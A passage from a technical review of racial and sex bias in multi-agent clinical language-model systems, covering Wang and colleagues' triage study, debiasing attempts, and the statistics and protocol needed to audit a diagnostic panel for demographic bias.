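| Separate answers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| After one round | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Committed decision | 3 | 2 |

Two agents at first gave the Black version the same level as the White version. After reading the other agents' answers, both switched to level 2. The other five decisions, such as whether to admit the patient, were the same for both versions.

Wang and colleagues point out that discussion removed the only dissent that favoured equal treatment. Someone reading either record would see five doctors in agreement and have no reason to suspect a problem. Discussion did not cause the unequal decisions here, since a simple majority vote on the separate answers would have produced the same two levels, but it did remove a warning sign. In a system that sent disagreements to a human, or to an arbitrator as CAMP does, the separate answers would have triggered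 a review and the final ones would not. The case doesn't show which level was right.

### Were the teams equally accurate for both versions?

The researchers compared the models' triage levels with the recorded ones for 60 of the patients. Individual agents matched the record in only 35% to 44% of answers, depending on the model. Discussion reduced Mistral's average error from 1.04 levels to about 0.95 but made little difference for the other four models.

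The average error for the two versions differed by no more than 0.044 of a level in any combination. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias is in how much care the models assign, not in how accurately they judge the patient. The distinction is sound, but the numbers support it less clearly than the paper suggests. An error difference of 0.044 is as large as the average triage gap. With MedGemma and SharedPool, the triage gap was 0.053 and the error difference was 0.044, in favour of the Black version. It would be inconsistent to treat the triage gap as a disparity and the error difference as negligible.

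The two measures are connected because the models tended to underestimate urgency. Llama's SharedPool team rated 53% of patients as less urgent than the record and 12% as more urgent, so moving a patient up a level often brought the answer closer to the record. In four of the five models, the Black version had the slightly lower error. Judged by the recorded levels, which are themselves often wrong, the bias in these teams may have mostly disadvantaged the White version, which the models were more likely to rate as able to wait.

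### Other groups and other decisions

The Hispanic version received more urgent triage than the White version in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the Asian version in 18. In the three exceptions, the gap was within 0.006 of zero. The average gap across the combinations was 0.044 for the Black version, 0.029 for the Hispanic version and 0.022 for the Asian version.

All three comparisons include the White version, so they can't show whether the other labels made triage more urgent or the label "White" made it less urgent. A comparison with the unlabelled version could settle this. The researchers ran that version but did not publish how its triage urgency differed from the others'.

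The direction was similar for the other decisions. When results were pooled across topologies, every model recommended slightly more tests, imaging, admissions and pain relief for the Black version of the patient. The differences in tests, imaging and admissions were all between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points. Differences in mental-health referrals had no consistent direction.

### A sex difference during the discussion

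Wang and colleagues tested sex with one model, Qwen3, on the 118 encounters where sex should make no clinical difference. They report no sex gap in the separate answers or in the committed decisions, but found one in between. In the Centralized topology, the imaging gap shifted in ten encounters between the separate answers and the first round of debate, each time in favour of the male version.

The paper describes this result as exploratory. If each move were equally likely to favour either sex, all ten would favour the same sex about once in 500 times. But a pattern could have appeared in any of six decisions, four topologies and several stages, so a coincidence somewhere is more likely than that.

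One of the paper's results also complicates the claim that the sex difference disappeared by the end. A combined score for all six decisions, which runs from −6 to 6, rose from 0.042 in the separate answers to 0.110 in the committed decisions. The researchers call this result small and secondary, but the score would not be expected to rise if the sex difference had disappeared.

A recommendation that an agent later withdraws can harm a patient only if someone acts on it. This could happen in a system that orders scans while its agents are still debating, or one that passes the discussion to a clinician.

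### Corrections at the last step and in every prompt

The researchers next tried to remove the race gap. Two of the corrections changed only the synthesis step. One added an instruction to ignore non-clinical attributes such as race, and the other, masking, gave the synthesis step the unlabelled version of the case. For a third correction, self-debiasing, the researchers changed the prompt for every agent and for the synthesis step, warning that language models can rely on stereotypes and asking for the same decisions for an otherwise identical patient of any group.

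| Correction | Average gap | Grew | Shrank | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | – | – | – |
| Fairness instruction at synthesis | 0.045 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Masking at synthesis | 0.044 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Self-debiasing for every agent | 0.071 | 17 | 3 | 0 |

Neither change at the synthesis step moved the gap by more than about 0.02 in any combination, probably because the five agents have already assigned their levels by then and often agree. A synthesis agent that receives five votes for level 2 will usually choose level 2, whether or not it is given the patient's race. It processes only one version of the patient, so it cannot detect that the other version received five votes for level 3.

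Self-debiasing increased the average gap by more than half, and the gap grew in all five models. Phi-4's gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078. This effect was larger and more consistent than any difference between the topologies.

Wang and colleagues argue that the gap widened under self-debiasing because correcting individual agents can't fix a disparity that arises from how the team combines their answers. That explanation is doubtful, because the gap already existed in the agents' separate answers. The warning may instead have drawn the models' attention to the patient's race, or led them to compensate for the under-treatment of Black patients. In Young and Matthews's triage audit, an instruction to ignore demographics also made two of the five models change their answers far more often. Wang's team did not test these explanations and reported only the gap in the team's committed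 answers under self-debiasing, so it is unclear at which stage the gap grew.

### Showing each agent a different version

Wang and colleagues recommend a correction called the Diverse-Perspective Ensemble. Each of the five agents receives a different version of the same patient (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or unlabelled). The agents debate as before, and the synthesis step then receives their final decisions along with the unlabelled version.

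In one example, the agent given the White version of a patient started at level 4, and the agent given the Black version started at level 3. After two rounds, all five agents agreed on level 3. The ordinary team had given the two versions different levels in two of its three runs.

The paper reports that the ensemble reduces the disparity by 67% to 94% in the SharedPool topology, but this figure compares two different measures. For an ordinary team, the gap is the difference between two committed decisions, made in separate discussions about two versions of the patient. For the ensemble, it is the difference between two agents in the same discussion, one reading the Black version and the other the White version, after they have seen each other's answers. Wang and colleagues call this second measure the internal gap.

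Agents that read one another's answers tend to agree, so a small internal gap mostly reflects the discussion itself. When these two agents started with different levels, they ended on the same one in 88% to 98% of runs in the SharedPool topology, and in 48% to 65% in the Layers topology, where each agent sees only one other. The internal gap in Layers ranged from 0.042 to 0.138, which the paper counts as a failure of the method.

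But the ensemble's committed decision can't depend on the patient's race label in any topology, because the five agents always read the same five versions, whatever the label in the real record, and the synthesis step reads none of them. As the researchers acknowledge, the committed gap is therefore zero by construction, apart from random variation, even in the Layers topology. This means the 67% to 94% figure does not measure how much more equally the system treats patients.

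Removing the label from every agent's input is simpler and also makes the committed gap zero by construction. In the SharedPool topology, this method's average error was within about 0.02 of a level of the ensemble's for every model. The researchers also ran the ordinary team on each version and averaged the committed decisions, with similar results.

Wang and colleagues argue that the ensemble has an advantage when a record contains proxies for race but no explicit label. They did not test this, and adding five different labels to a note would leave any stigmatising phrase in place.

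Neither method would suit diagnoses such as mastitis, where the patient's sex is useful evidence. Race is seldom useful in triage, so removing the race label looks like the better starting point.

### A team of five different models

An appendix reports one test of a mixed team, which used the SharedPool topology with one agent from each of the five models and Qwen3 at the synthesis step. The team's gap was 0.044 in the separate answers and 0.017 in the committed decision. The five single-model teams with the same topology had gaps of 0.025 to 0.069 in their committed decisions. The mixed team also had the lowest error of any team in the study.

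The direction of the bias did not change. The Black version received more urgent triage in all three runs, and all five members still leaned that way after the last round, as one would expect when every model shares the bias. The bias did shrink, which is encouraging, but this result comes from a single team, and the drop amounts to about ten triage levels across 360 pairs. Mistral's teams alone varied by more than that before any discussion.

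### Would an audit of the model alone have found the bias?

The paper's title refers to systems that "launder" a disparity. This happens in a case when the committed decisions differ between versions of the patient, each version's record looks acceptable on its own, and no step compares the versions. Wang and colleagues conclude that only an audit that runs the whole system on several versions of a patient can detect this.

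The results support part of that conclusion, since checking one version of the patient at a time did not reveal the race gap. Accuracy looked similar for both versions, and the agents' 23,021 written explanations contained only twelve mentions of demographics, eight of which cited race as a risk factor for disease.

However, an ordinary counterfactual audit of the single model would have found the race gap. All five models showed it in their separate answers, in the same direction as in every committed decision. A single model also meets all three conditions of the definition, so laundering, as defined, does not require a team. The only evidence that a team can develop a bias its model lacks is the imaging result for sex, which is much weaker.

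There are still good reasons to test the whole team. The size of the committed gap was hard to predict from the separate answers, and the seemingly harmless self-debiasing instruction made the gap larger. Testing only single answers would also miss steps in CAMP such as panel assembly.

### How far the results apply to CAMP

CAMP differs from these teams in ways that could matter. Its specialists have different roles, vote separately and judge diagnoses from a long hospital note, while the clearest gap in Wang's study was in triage levels based on a few lines of structured data. Wang's models were all open-weight, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers chose them partly to keep patient data on their own computers. Llama 3.3 and MedGemma are closely related to two of CAMP's backbones, but the study included nothing comparable to GPT-5.4.

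The final step also differs between the two systems. Wang's synthesis agent reads five often unanimous decisions without the reasons for them, while CAMP's arbitrator handles only cases where the specialists disagree and reads their arguments. The arbitrator therefore has more opportunity to overrule a biased vote, but also more discretion that could let in its own bias. Because of these differences, the fact that fairness instructions failed at Wang's synthesis step is only weak evidence that they would fail in CAMP's arbitration.

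The result transfers better to diagnoses that CAMP settles by strong consensus, since a correction at the arbitration step would never reach them.

### When one agent is biased on purpose

Other researchers have deliberately given one agent a bias and watched how the rest of the system responds. In *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, Hassan, Liu and colleagues simulated a consultation with GPT-4.1 in every role. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent, ordered tests from a measurement agent, and chose a type of specialist to consult before giving a diagnosis.

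In the biased conditions, the doctor agent's prompt described a prejudice. In one prompt, the doctor was uncomfortable with the patient's sexual orientation and did not trust the patient's judgement. There were 11 prejudices of this kind and 22 cognitive biases, such as overconfidence. Each condition used 25 exam-style cases from MedQA and 25 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The table shows the share of correct diagnoses.

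| Doctor agent's prompt | MedQA | *New England Journal* cases |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 80% | 52% |
| Race | 56% | 40% |
| Gender | 76% | 36% |
| Weight | 76% | 28% |
| Cultural background | 76% | 44% |

In one conversation, the doctor agent given the race prompt settled on sickle cell disease because the patient was a young Black man, and decided that the patient needed no further tests before treatment. Consulting a specialist evidently did not undo all the harmful effects of such prompts. But Hassan and colleagues did not test the biased doctor agent without the specialist, so their results can't show whether the specialist helped.

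The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. A difference of four percentage points is one case out of 25. All 33 biased prompts lowered accuracy on both sets of cases, including the prompts that had nothing to do with demographics. It may be that any distracting instruction lowers accuracy, or that the unbiased run, which every comparison shares, happened to go well. With some other models, certain biased prompts appeared to raise accuracy.

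The experiment kept the patients the same and changed what the doctor agent was told to believe about them. It shows how much damage an openly prejudiced lead agent could do, whereas Wang's study measures a bias the models already had.

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied a pair of agents that disagreed about fairness. In each of 600 negotiations, the agents discussed over three rounds how to divide scarce hospital resources, including three intensive care places and two ventilators, among eight invented patients. One agent followed an ethical framework it retrieved from reference documents. Its partner either had no such guidance or was prompted to put some demographic groups ahead of clinical need.

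One score is the share of clinical needs met for the worst-off of the eight patients. A need counts as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource. The table gives the average score for each agent's final proposal.

| Framework of the guided agent | Guided agent, neutral partner | Guided agent, biased partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (greatest total benefit) | 0.504 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
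| Egalitarian (least inequality) | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian (best outcome for the worst-off) | 0.668 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight for the disadvantaged) | 0.743 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics (extra weight for the vulnerable) | 0.703 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

Chaki and colleagues conclude that the guided agent moderates its partner's bias by arguing against it, but doesn't remove it. They also describe fairness as emerging from negotiation, and report joint outcomes that neither agent would have reached alone. The table doesn't establish these claims, because it gives the agents' separate final proposals rather than a joint decision, and it leaves out their opening proposals, which are needed to measure how far the biased agent moved. The figures do show that the biased agent influenced the guided one. With all five frameworks, the guided agent's proposal was worse for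 the worst-off patient when its partner was biased.

Chaki's study is more useful as a contrast with Wang's. One agent in Chaki's negotiations always had a reason to object to the bias, whereas Wang's agents all leaned the same way, so objections were less likely to come up and had few supporters when they did. CAMP's specialists all use the same underlying model, so they are more like Wang's agents.

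*Multi-Turn LLM Systems for Diagnostic Decision-Making*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, used AgentClinic, a simulated clinic in which agents talk to one another over several turns. Its abstract reports "systematic emergent biases across demographic categories" but doesn't give their size or direction. Without those details, the finding is a reason to test agent conversations, but it can't show whether conversation adds to a model's bias.

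### Do agentic workflows reduce racial bias?

A two-agent workflow gave a more favourable result. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) asked models to list ten possible diagnoses for each of ten real emergency cases, with the patient described as Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. They ran every version ten times and compared where the experts' top three diagnoses appeared in the lists.

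DeepSeek V3 showed the least racial difference of five models, so the researchers built a workflow around it. A search agent looked up the case on the web and drafted a list of diagnoses. A retrieval agent then wrote the final list, with instructions to give 10% of the weight to that draft and 90% to a database of real cases with expert diagnoses.

| Measure | DeepSeek V3 alone | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
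| Average difference between groups, in places on the list | 0.259 | 0.164 |
| Comparisons with a significant difference | 0% | 1.67% |

The average difference fell by 37%, but the share of significant comparisons rose. Ten cases and six pairs of groups make 60 comparisons, so 1.67% is a single comparison. Chance alone would produce about three significant results at the usual threshold. DeepSeek V3 showed little detectable bias with or without the workflow, so there was little room to measure an improvement.

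The database may explain the smaller average difference. If it contained the ten test cases, the retrieval agent could have looked up the expert list and given much the same answer whatever the patient's race. Xing and Gouliev do not say that they excluded those cases. They also did not measure the accuracy of the workflow's diagnoses for each group.

Even if the improvement is real, it does not conflict with Wang's findings. The two agents in this workflow don't debate or vote. The retrieval agent receives evidence from outside the model, and strong evidence reduces the influence of the model's own associations. CAMP's specialists all work from the same note and get no outside evidence.

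In *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of ten small agents that reason, retrieve medical evidence, check safety and judge the result. A group of Llama agents with three billion parameters each answered 84.6% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 59.8% for a single Llama model with 70 billion. This gain in accuracy is not evidence of less bias, because the gap between demographic groups could be smaller, equal or larger. Wang's study is more informative about bias because it compares the same agents' answers to two versions of each patient, before and after the agents read one another's answers.

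## How can an audit tell demographic bias from random variation?

An audit can tell demographic bias from random variation by measuring how often a system changes its decision when the same case is repeated, and by testing across many patients whether changing only the demographic details shifts decisions in favour of one group. Comparing one run of each version of a case does neither. In one case from Wang and colleagues, a team of Qwen3 agents assigned the Black version of a patient Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level 3 in all three runs, but assigned the White version level 4, then 3, then 4. An auditor comparing one run of each would therefore find a gap or no gap depending on which run of the White version they used.

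### How often does an agent change its own decision?

The instability floor is the rate at which a system changes its decision when researchers rerun an identical case. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it with FairMedAgent, a testing program they built and released. They put 16 invented cases through a fixed sequence of steps in which the model triages the patient, orders tests, receives fixed results, decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes, and plans the follow-up. They recorded six yes-or-no actions from each run.

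The main model, which the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, ran ten times on each of 16 cases. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so comparing each pair on six actions across all the cases gives 4,320 comparisons. The two answers differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care, 14.2% for admission and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for that last action, so its vagueness may explain some of the disagreement.

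The model gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action, so all the random variation came from the other 21.

| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 2.7% |
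| GPT-OSS-20B (separate check, at temperature 1) | 10.0% | 2.4% |

Model size did not predict the floor. The two smallest models, Phi-3 Mini and Qwen3 4B, had the highest and the lowest.

Setting the temperature to 0 removed all disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but not in GPT-OSS-20B, which they used through a commercial service. Such services process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations.

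Taking the majority answer from five runs lowered the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting helps most when a model strongly favours one answer and hardly helps when its answers are almost evenly split.

Both methods also change the system being tested, because they can make a system that only slightly favors one decision choose it every time. An audit should therefore use the same settings as the hospital.

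The study's 16 cases are too few for precise estimates. In an earlier test with four cases, the main model's estimated floor was 13.6%, and two of the six actions never varied. Even with 16 cases, the confidence intervals for four of the main model's six actions include zero. The study is good evidence that floors can be large and differ between models, but an auditor can't apply its figures to another system.

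A small pilot shows how easily random variation can look like bias. Changing the reference patient to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions. This would have looked like a demographic effect without a rerun of the reference patient, which changed 5 of 24 decisions even though the description was identical. Neither count is reliable, however, because a fault in the pilot gave the reference patient's prescribing prompt different wording.

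Overall rates can stay stable even when individual decisions vary from run to run. Omar's team reran 100 of its emergency cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that individual decisions could still have changed often, in opposite directions.

### Why the flip rate hides small effects

Suppose a system takes an action, such as admitting the patient, with probability *p* for one version and *q* for the other, and each run is independent. The two decisions differ when the system acts for only one of the versions, so

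expected flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

The floor for one version is the chance that two runs of that version differ, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the first and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the second. The average of the two floors is *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, or (*p* − *q*)². Therefore,

expected flip rate = average floor + (*p* − *q*)².

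Suppose the system admits one version of a case 50% of the time and the other 60% of the time. Two runs of the same version would disagree at a rate of 0.50 for the first and 0.48 for the second, so the average floor is 0.49. The expected flip rate between the two versions is 0.50, so a ten-point demographic effect raises the flip rate by only one percentage point. In 1,000 cases, an auditor would expect 500 flips instead of 490, and chance alone could easily move the count by more than 10.

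A flip rate close to the floor, the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is rerun, is not evidence of fairness. In the audit *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, changing the patient's identity altered answers slightly more often than rerunning the prompt did, with a median excess of 0.5 percentage points over 102 combinations of model setting, demographic cue and outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, a shift of about seven percentage points in the probability of a yes would produce that excess (√0.005 ≈ 0.07). The audit's equivalence tests are better evidence that the effects were small, because they use the direction and size of each difference.

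The auditor also needs the floor, the rate at which repeated runs on the same version disagree, for both versions. If the system admits the patient in 80% of runs on one version and 90% on the other, the first version's floor is 32%, but the flip rate between versions is only 26%. An auditor who compared the flip rate with only that floor would think the swap made the system more consistent.

Flip rates reveal large effects on a few patients better than small effects on everyone. If every patient's probability of admission shifts by ten percentage points, the squared term adds one percentage point to the flip rate. If the same average shift comes from one patient in ten, whose decision changes every time, it adds ten.

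The floor from reruns and the flip rate from identity swaps are comparable only if researchers handle random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices, the same way in both. In the pain-management audit, Ministral 3 14B changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.1% of reruns that changed only the seed, but in 7.6% of identity swaps that reused the seed. When the swaps also used different seeds, the rate was 18.8%.

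Reusing a seed can make an audit more precise by removing some random variation, but it gave no benefit in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies a similar idea to comparisons between models, where using the same source of randomness for each model reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%.

### Testing the direction of the changes

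Under random variation alone, flips should favour each version about equally often. McNemar's test checks this using discordant pairs, meaning pairs in which the system acts for one version of the patient and not for the other. If *b* pairs favour one version and *c* favour the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the label had no effect, a split uneven enough to give a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). A split of 60 to 40 gives 4.0, just over the threshold, while 55 to 45 gives 1.0.

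The test can detect bias that barely changes the flip rate. If the system admits the first version of a patient with 50% probability and the second with 60%, it would admit only the second in 30% of pairs and only the first in 20%. The flip rate would be one percentage point above the average floor, but the discordant pairs would split 60 to 40. The test needs only one run of each version per patient, and the auditor does not have to know the floor. Signed counts also avoid the problem with the absolute gaps in *DUCX*, which chance alone pushes above zero.

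*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, has considerably less power to detect a real difference than the standard version.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated the exact test with probabilities based on their main model. In one simulation, the demographic label raised the probability of the action by ten percentage points in every case. In another, it raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half. The table shows how often the test detected an effect.

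| Cases | Same direction in every case | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 5.2% |

The test almost never detected an effect with 16 cases, but detected the same effect nearly every time with 300. The opposing effects cancelled each other out, so the test missed them at every sample size.

### How many patients does an audit need?

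The number depends on how uneven the split is and how often the decisions differ. If *s* is the share of discordant pairs that favour the more favoured version, an audit that tests at the 5% level and has an 80% chance of detecting the effect needs about

discordant pairs = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*s*(1 − *s*))]² / (*s* − 0.5)².

An audit needs 194 discordant pairs to detect a 60:40 split. If 10% of all pairs are discordant, it needs about 1,940 independent patients. It could then detect a net difference of two percentage points, because 6% of pairs would favour one version and 4% the other.

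| Discordant pairs | Share favouring each version | Net difference | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% and 2% | 6 points | About 200 |
| 10% | 6% and 4% | 2 points | About 1,940 |
| 24% | 13% and 11% | 2 points | About 4,700 |

In the last row, the demographic effect is the same size as in the row above, but the discordance rate is similar to Phi-3 Mini's floor. An audit of a model this unstable needs more than twice as many patients.

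As a planning example, Bellibatlu and colleagues use 25 discordant pairs, which would take about 289 cases at their main model's floor. They note that this is not a power calculation. By the formula above, 25 pairs would be enough only if the split were about 77:23 or more uneven.

CAMP's main test used 2,000 cases, which would barely be enough to detect a two-point effect on a decision made once per patient. That sample would be too small for a diagnosis that appeared on only 5% of the candidate lists, which would leave 100 patients. Counting every diagnosis on a patient's list as a separate case would not solve this, because decisions about the same patient are related. Running two versions of all 2,000 cases would take about 62 million tokens, based on the average of about 15,500 tokens per note that Lu and colleagues report with Llama-3.1-70B.

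### Why repeated runs do not replace patients

An auditor who ran the system 17 times on each of 120 patients would collect 2,040 pairs but still have only 120 patients. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the model's random choices, from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Repeated runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise.

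Suppose the decisions differ between the Black and White versions of only ten patients, and each patient gives the same result in all 12 repeated runs. The decisions favour the Black version for seven patients and the White version for three. This 7 to 3 split has a χ² of 1.6, which could easily be chance. Counting all 120 runs separately turns it into a split of 84 to 36 with a χ² of 19.2, which looks like overwhelming evidence of bias.

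A version of McNemar's test by Durkalski and colleagues corrects for this. As *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes it, the test first calculates a net result for each group of related pairs:

χ² = [Σ (*b*ₖ − *c*ₖ)/*n*ₖ]² / Σ [(*b*ₖ − *c*ₖ)/*n*ₖ]².

In an audit, *k* would be a patient, *n*ₖ would be the number of paired runs for that patient, and *b*ₖ and *c*ₖ would be the numbers of those runs that favoured each version. In the example, the formula gives 1.6, the same value as counting patients.

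### What the counts from clinical teams show

The same problem affects the triage results for clinical teams. Wang and colleagues report 1,440 paired readings per model for the answers agents gave separately before discussion, 12 from each of the 120 patients.

The table gives p-values from McNemar's test under two assumptions. One is that all readings are independent, and the other is that all 12 readings of a patient always agree, which divides χ² by 12.

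| Model | Black version more urgent : White version more urgent | p-value if readings are independent | p-value if a patient's readings always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80:25 | Below 0.0001 | 0.12 |
| Mistral | 127:26 | Below 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| MedGemma | 93:24 | Below 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 63:26 | Below 0.0001 | 0.26 |
| Llama | 99:11 | Below 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The relevant p-value depends on the question. The smaller p-values apply when testing whether the race label affected triage for any of these 120 patients. If it had no effect, each discordant reading would be a separate coin toss, even when several came from the same patient. Random variation is not a plausible explanation for any of the five results, so the label did affect triage in this set of cases.

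Whether the models would favour the Black version on average in a new group of patients is less certain. The p-value for that question lies between the values in the two columns. It is probably not as high as the value in the last column, because random variation spreads flips over more patients. A firmer answer would require the number of patients behind each count, which Wang and colleagues do not report. They describe their figures as descriptive estimates and rest their conclusions on the consistent direction across models. That consistency makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a quirk of the shared cases.

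The counts for the teams' committed decisions are smaller, with 360 pairs for each combination of model and team design. In 4 of the 20 combinations, the split would not be significant at the 5% level even if each run counted as a separate patient. The most even split was Mistral's 20 to 13 with the Decentralized topology. Even Llama's 14 to 0 split with SharedPool could come from as few as five patients, because each patient was run three times. Five patients would all lean the same way by chance about one time in 16.

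### What changes for a panel?

A panel has more steps at which its output can vary. CAMP makes at least five model calls per case, for the first judgement, the panel assembly and three specialist reviews. If each call had an independent 5% chance of giving a different result on a rerun, at least one call would differ in 23% of reruns (1 − 0.95⁵).

The calls are not independent, though. If the attending agent picks different specialists on a rerun, the specialists' prompts change, and the new votes can change which diagnoses go to arbitration. In FairMedAgent, a different triage decision changes the prompts that follow, so the floors for later steps include variation from earlier ones. Some of this variation may not change the result of the vote, so an auditor can't calculate a panel's floor from the floors of its agents.

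The final result can also stay the same across runs when the steps leading to it vary. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran small models five times on identical tasks in a simulated medical records system. Llama 3.1 8B, at a temperature of 0.7, placed at least one order, such as a test or a medication, in 43 of the 50 tasks. The orders differed between runs in all 43, but in 22 of them the benchmark recorded the same failing result every time. A panel's final decision could also stay the same while its membership and votes change, so each stage needs its own baseline for run-to-run variation.

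It is also hard to tell whether a change at one stage caused a change at the next. Suppose 20% of patients are borderline, and for them the panel and the final decision each change in half of all reruns, independently of each other. For everyone else, neither changes. The final decision would change in 50% of reruns where the panel changed and in about 6% of those where it stayed the same. This looks like strong evidence that the panel affects the decision, although in this example it has no effect. To avoid this mistake, Bellibatlu and colleagues propose setting the earlier step to each of its possible values and then running the later steps.

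A demographic swap can also change a panel's membership in ways that help some patients and harm others. If the patient is described as a woman, one patient's panel might lose its cardiologist and no longer diagnose a heart condition correctly, while another's might gain a gynaecologist who finds a condition that the original panel missed. The two changes would cancel out in McNemar's test and in any average gap.

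The flip rate is useful here because effects in opposite directions don't cancel out. If an auditor runs both versions several times, the flip rate minus the average floor estimates the average squared effect, and squaring removes the direction. Shifts of ten points in either direction would still add only one point to the flip rate, but shifts of 50 points would add 25. If the effect is likely to have the same direction within certain groups of patients, such as those with chest pain, the auditor can also choose those groups in advance and run McNemar's test separately on each.

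Studying one patient at a time takes many more runs. An auditor would need almost 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling an admission probability of 50% from one of 60% for a single patient.

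## What would a bias audit of a clinical panel need to measure?

An audit of a clinical panel would need to measure whether the committed decision changes with the patient's demographics, which stage causes the change, and whether the system makes more errors for some groups of real patients. No published study appears to have measured all three in a system like CAMP. The protocol below therefore combines the whole-system comparison used by Wang's team and the controls in FairMedAgent with stage-by-stage measures that remain untested on a clinical panel.

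### Comparing committed decisions

The auditor starts by running the whole system on several demographic versions of each note and comparing the committed decisions. Wang and colleagues call this a cross-version audit. Two sexes and four racial labels (Black, White, Hispanic and Asian) give eight versions.

Hospital notes are harder to edit than short triage vignettes. CAMP's input notes average 621 words, and a patient's sex can appear in pronouns, past operations and family history. An auditor can change the patient's race by inserting one descriptor at a fixed place in the note, but has to edit every pronoun to change the sex. The auditor also has to exclude notes that fit only one sex, such as one that mentions a hysterectomy, from the sex comparison.

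An audit also needs to control for the wording of its descriptors. Bellibatlu and colleagues use a one-line descriptor with the same number of words in every version, because an earlier design of theirs had mixed the effect of limited English proficiency with that of different phrasing. Their program also includes a version with a sham attribute and one with a rare word. If an irrelevant detail shifts decisions as much as a racial label does, the model may be reacting to any change in the text rather than to race.

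For each candidate diagnosis, let *a* be the share of repeated runs in which the system accepts it. Over *n* patients, the difference between versions A and B is

acceptance gap = (1/*n*) × Σ [*a*(version A) − *a*(version B)].

The auditor should calculate this separately for correct and incorrect candidates. If the system accepts more of the correct diagnoses and fewer of the incorrect ones for version A, then version A gets better decisions in both respects, but the two differences partly cancel in a combined average. As in any counterfactual audit, the auditor also needs enough patients for a signed test and enough repeated runs to estimate the instability floor.

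### What to record at each stage

CAMP's logs already contain most of the data an auditor needs to compare the earlier stages. In the table, "A − B" means the value for version A minus the value for version B.

| Stage | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Acceptance | Diagnoses accepted / all candidate diagnoses, A − B |
| Panel assembly | Recruitment of a specialty | Panels that include it / all panels, A − B |
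| Panel assembly | Excess panel change | *d*(A, B) − ½[*d*(A, A′) + *d*(B, B′)] |
| Panel assembly | Focus on a finding | Panels with a directive that names it / all panels, A − B |
| Voting | KEEP, REFUSE or NEUTRAL share | In-scope votes of that type / all in-scope votes, A − B |
| Voting | Confidence | Mean score for in-scope votes of one type, A − B |
| Routing | Share taking each route | Diagnoses taking the route / all candidate diagnoses, A − B |
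| Arbitration | Overrides towards acceptance | Diagnoses accepted / those with a REFUSE majority, A − B |
| Arbitration | Overrides towards rejection | Diagnoses rejected / those with a KEEP majority, A − B |

The excess panel change measures whether a demographic swap changes the panel more than a rerun does. The distance between two panels is 1 − (number of shared specialties / 3), and *d* is the average of this distance. A′ and B′ are reruns of versions A and B. For example, two panels that are identical except that one has a cardiologist and the other a psychiatrist are one third apart.

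Like the flip rate, this measure makes real effects look small. If every panel has three different specialties, the excess equals the sum of the squared recruitment gaps divided by six. If version A gets a cardiologist 27 percentage points more often than version B, and a psychiatrist 27 points less often, the excess is only about 0.02 (2 × 0.27² / 6). The recruitment gaps are easier to interpret and also show which version gets each specialty more often.

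Before comparing panels, the auditor has to map job titles to a fixed list, so that "cardiologist" and "interventional cardiologist" do not count as different specialties. Directives need human judgement, so reviewers who do not know which version of the patient each directive belongs to could mark whether it names an important finding, such as an abnormal heart tracing.

Votes are most informative when the diagnosis falls within the specialist's field. CAMP's printed prompt asks each specialist to state whether a diagnosis is in scope and how strong the evidence is, but the auditor should not rely on the model's own judgment of scope. If a cardiologist agent treated chest pain as outside its field more often for women, a comparison limited to the diagnoses it called in scope would leave out those votes. Before the audit begins, clinicians could instead list the diagnoses each specialty should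 be able to judge.

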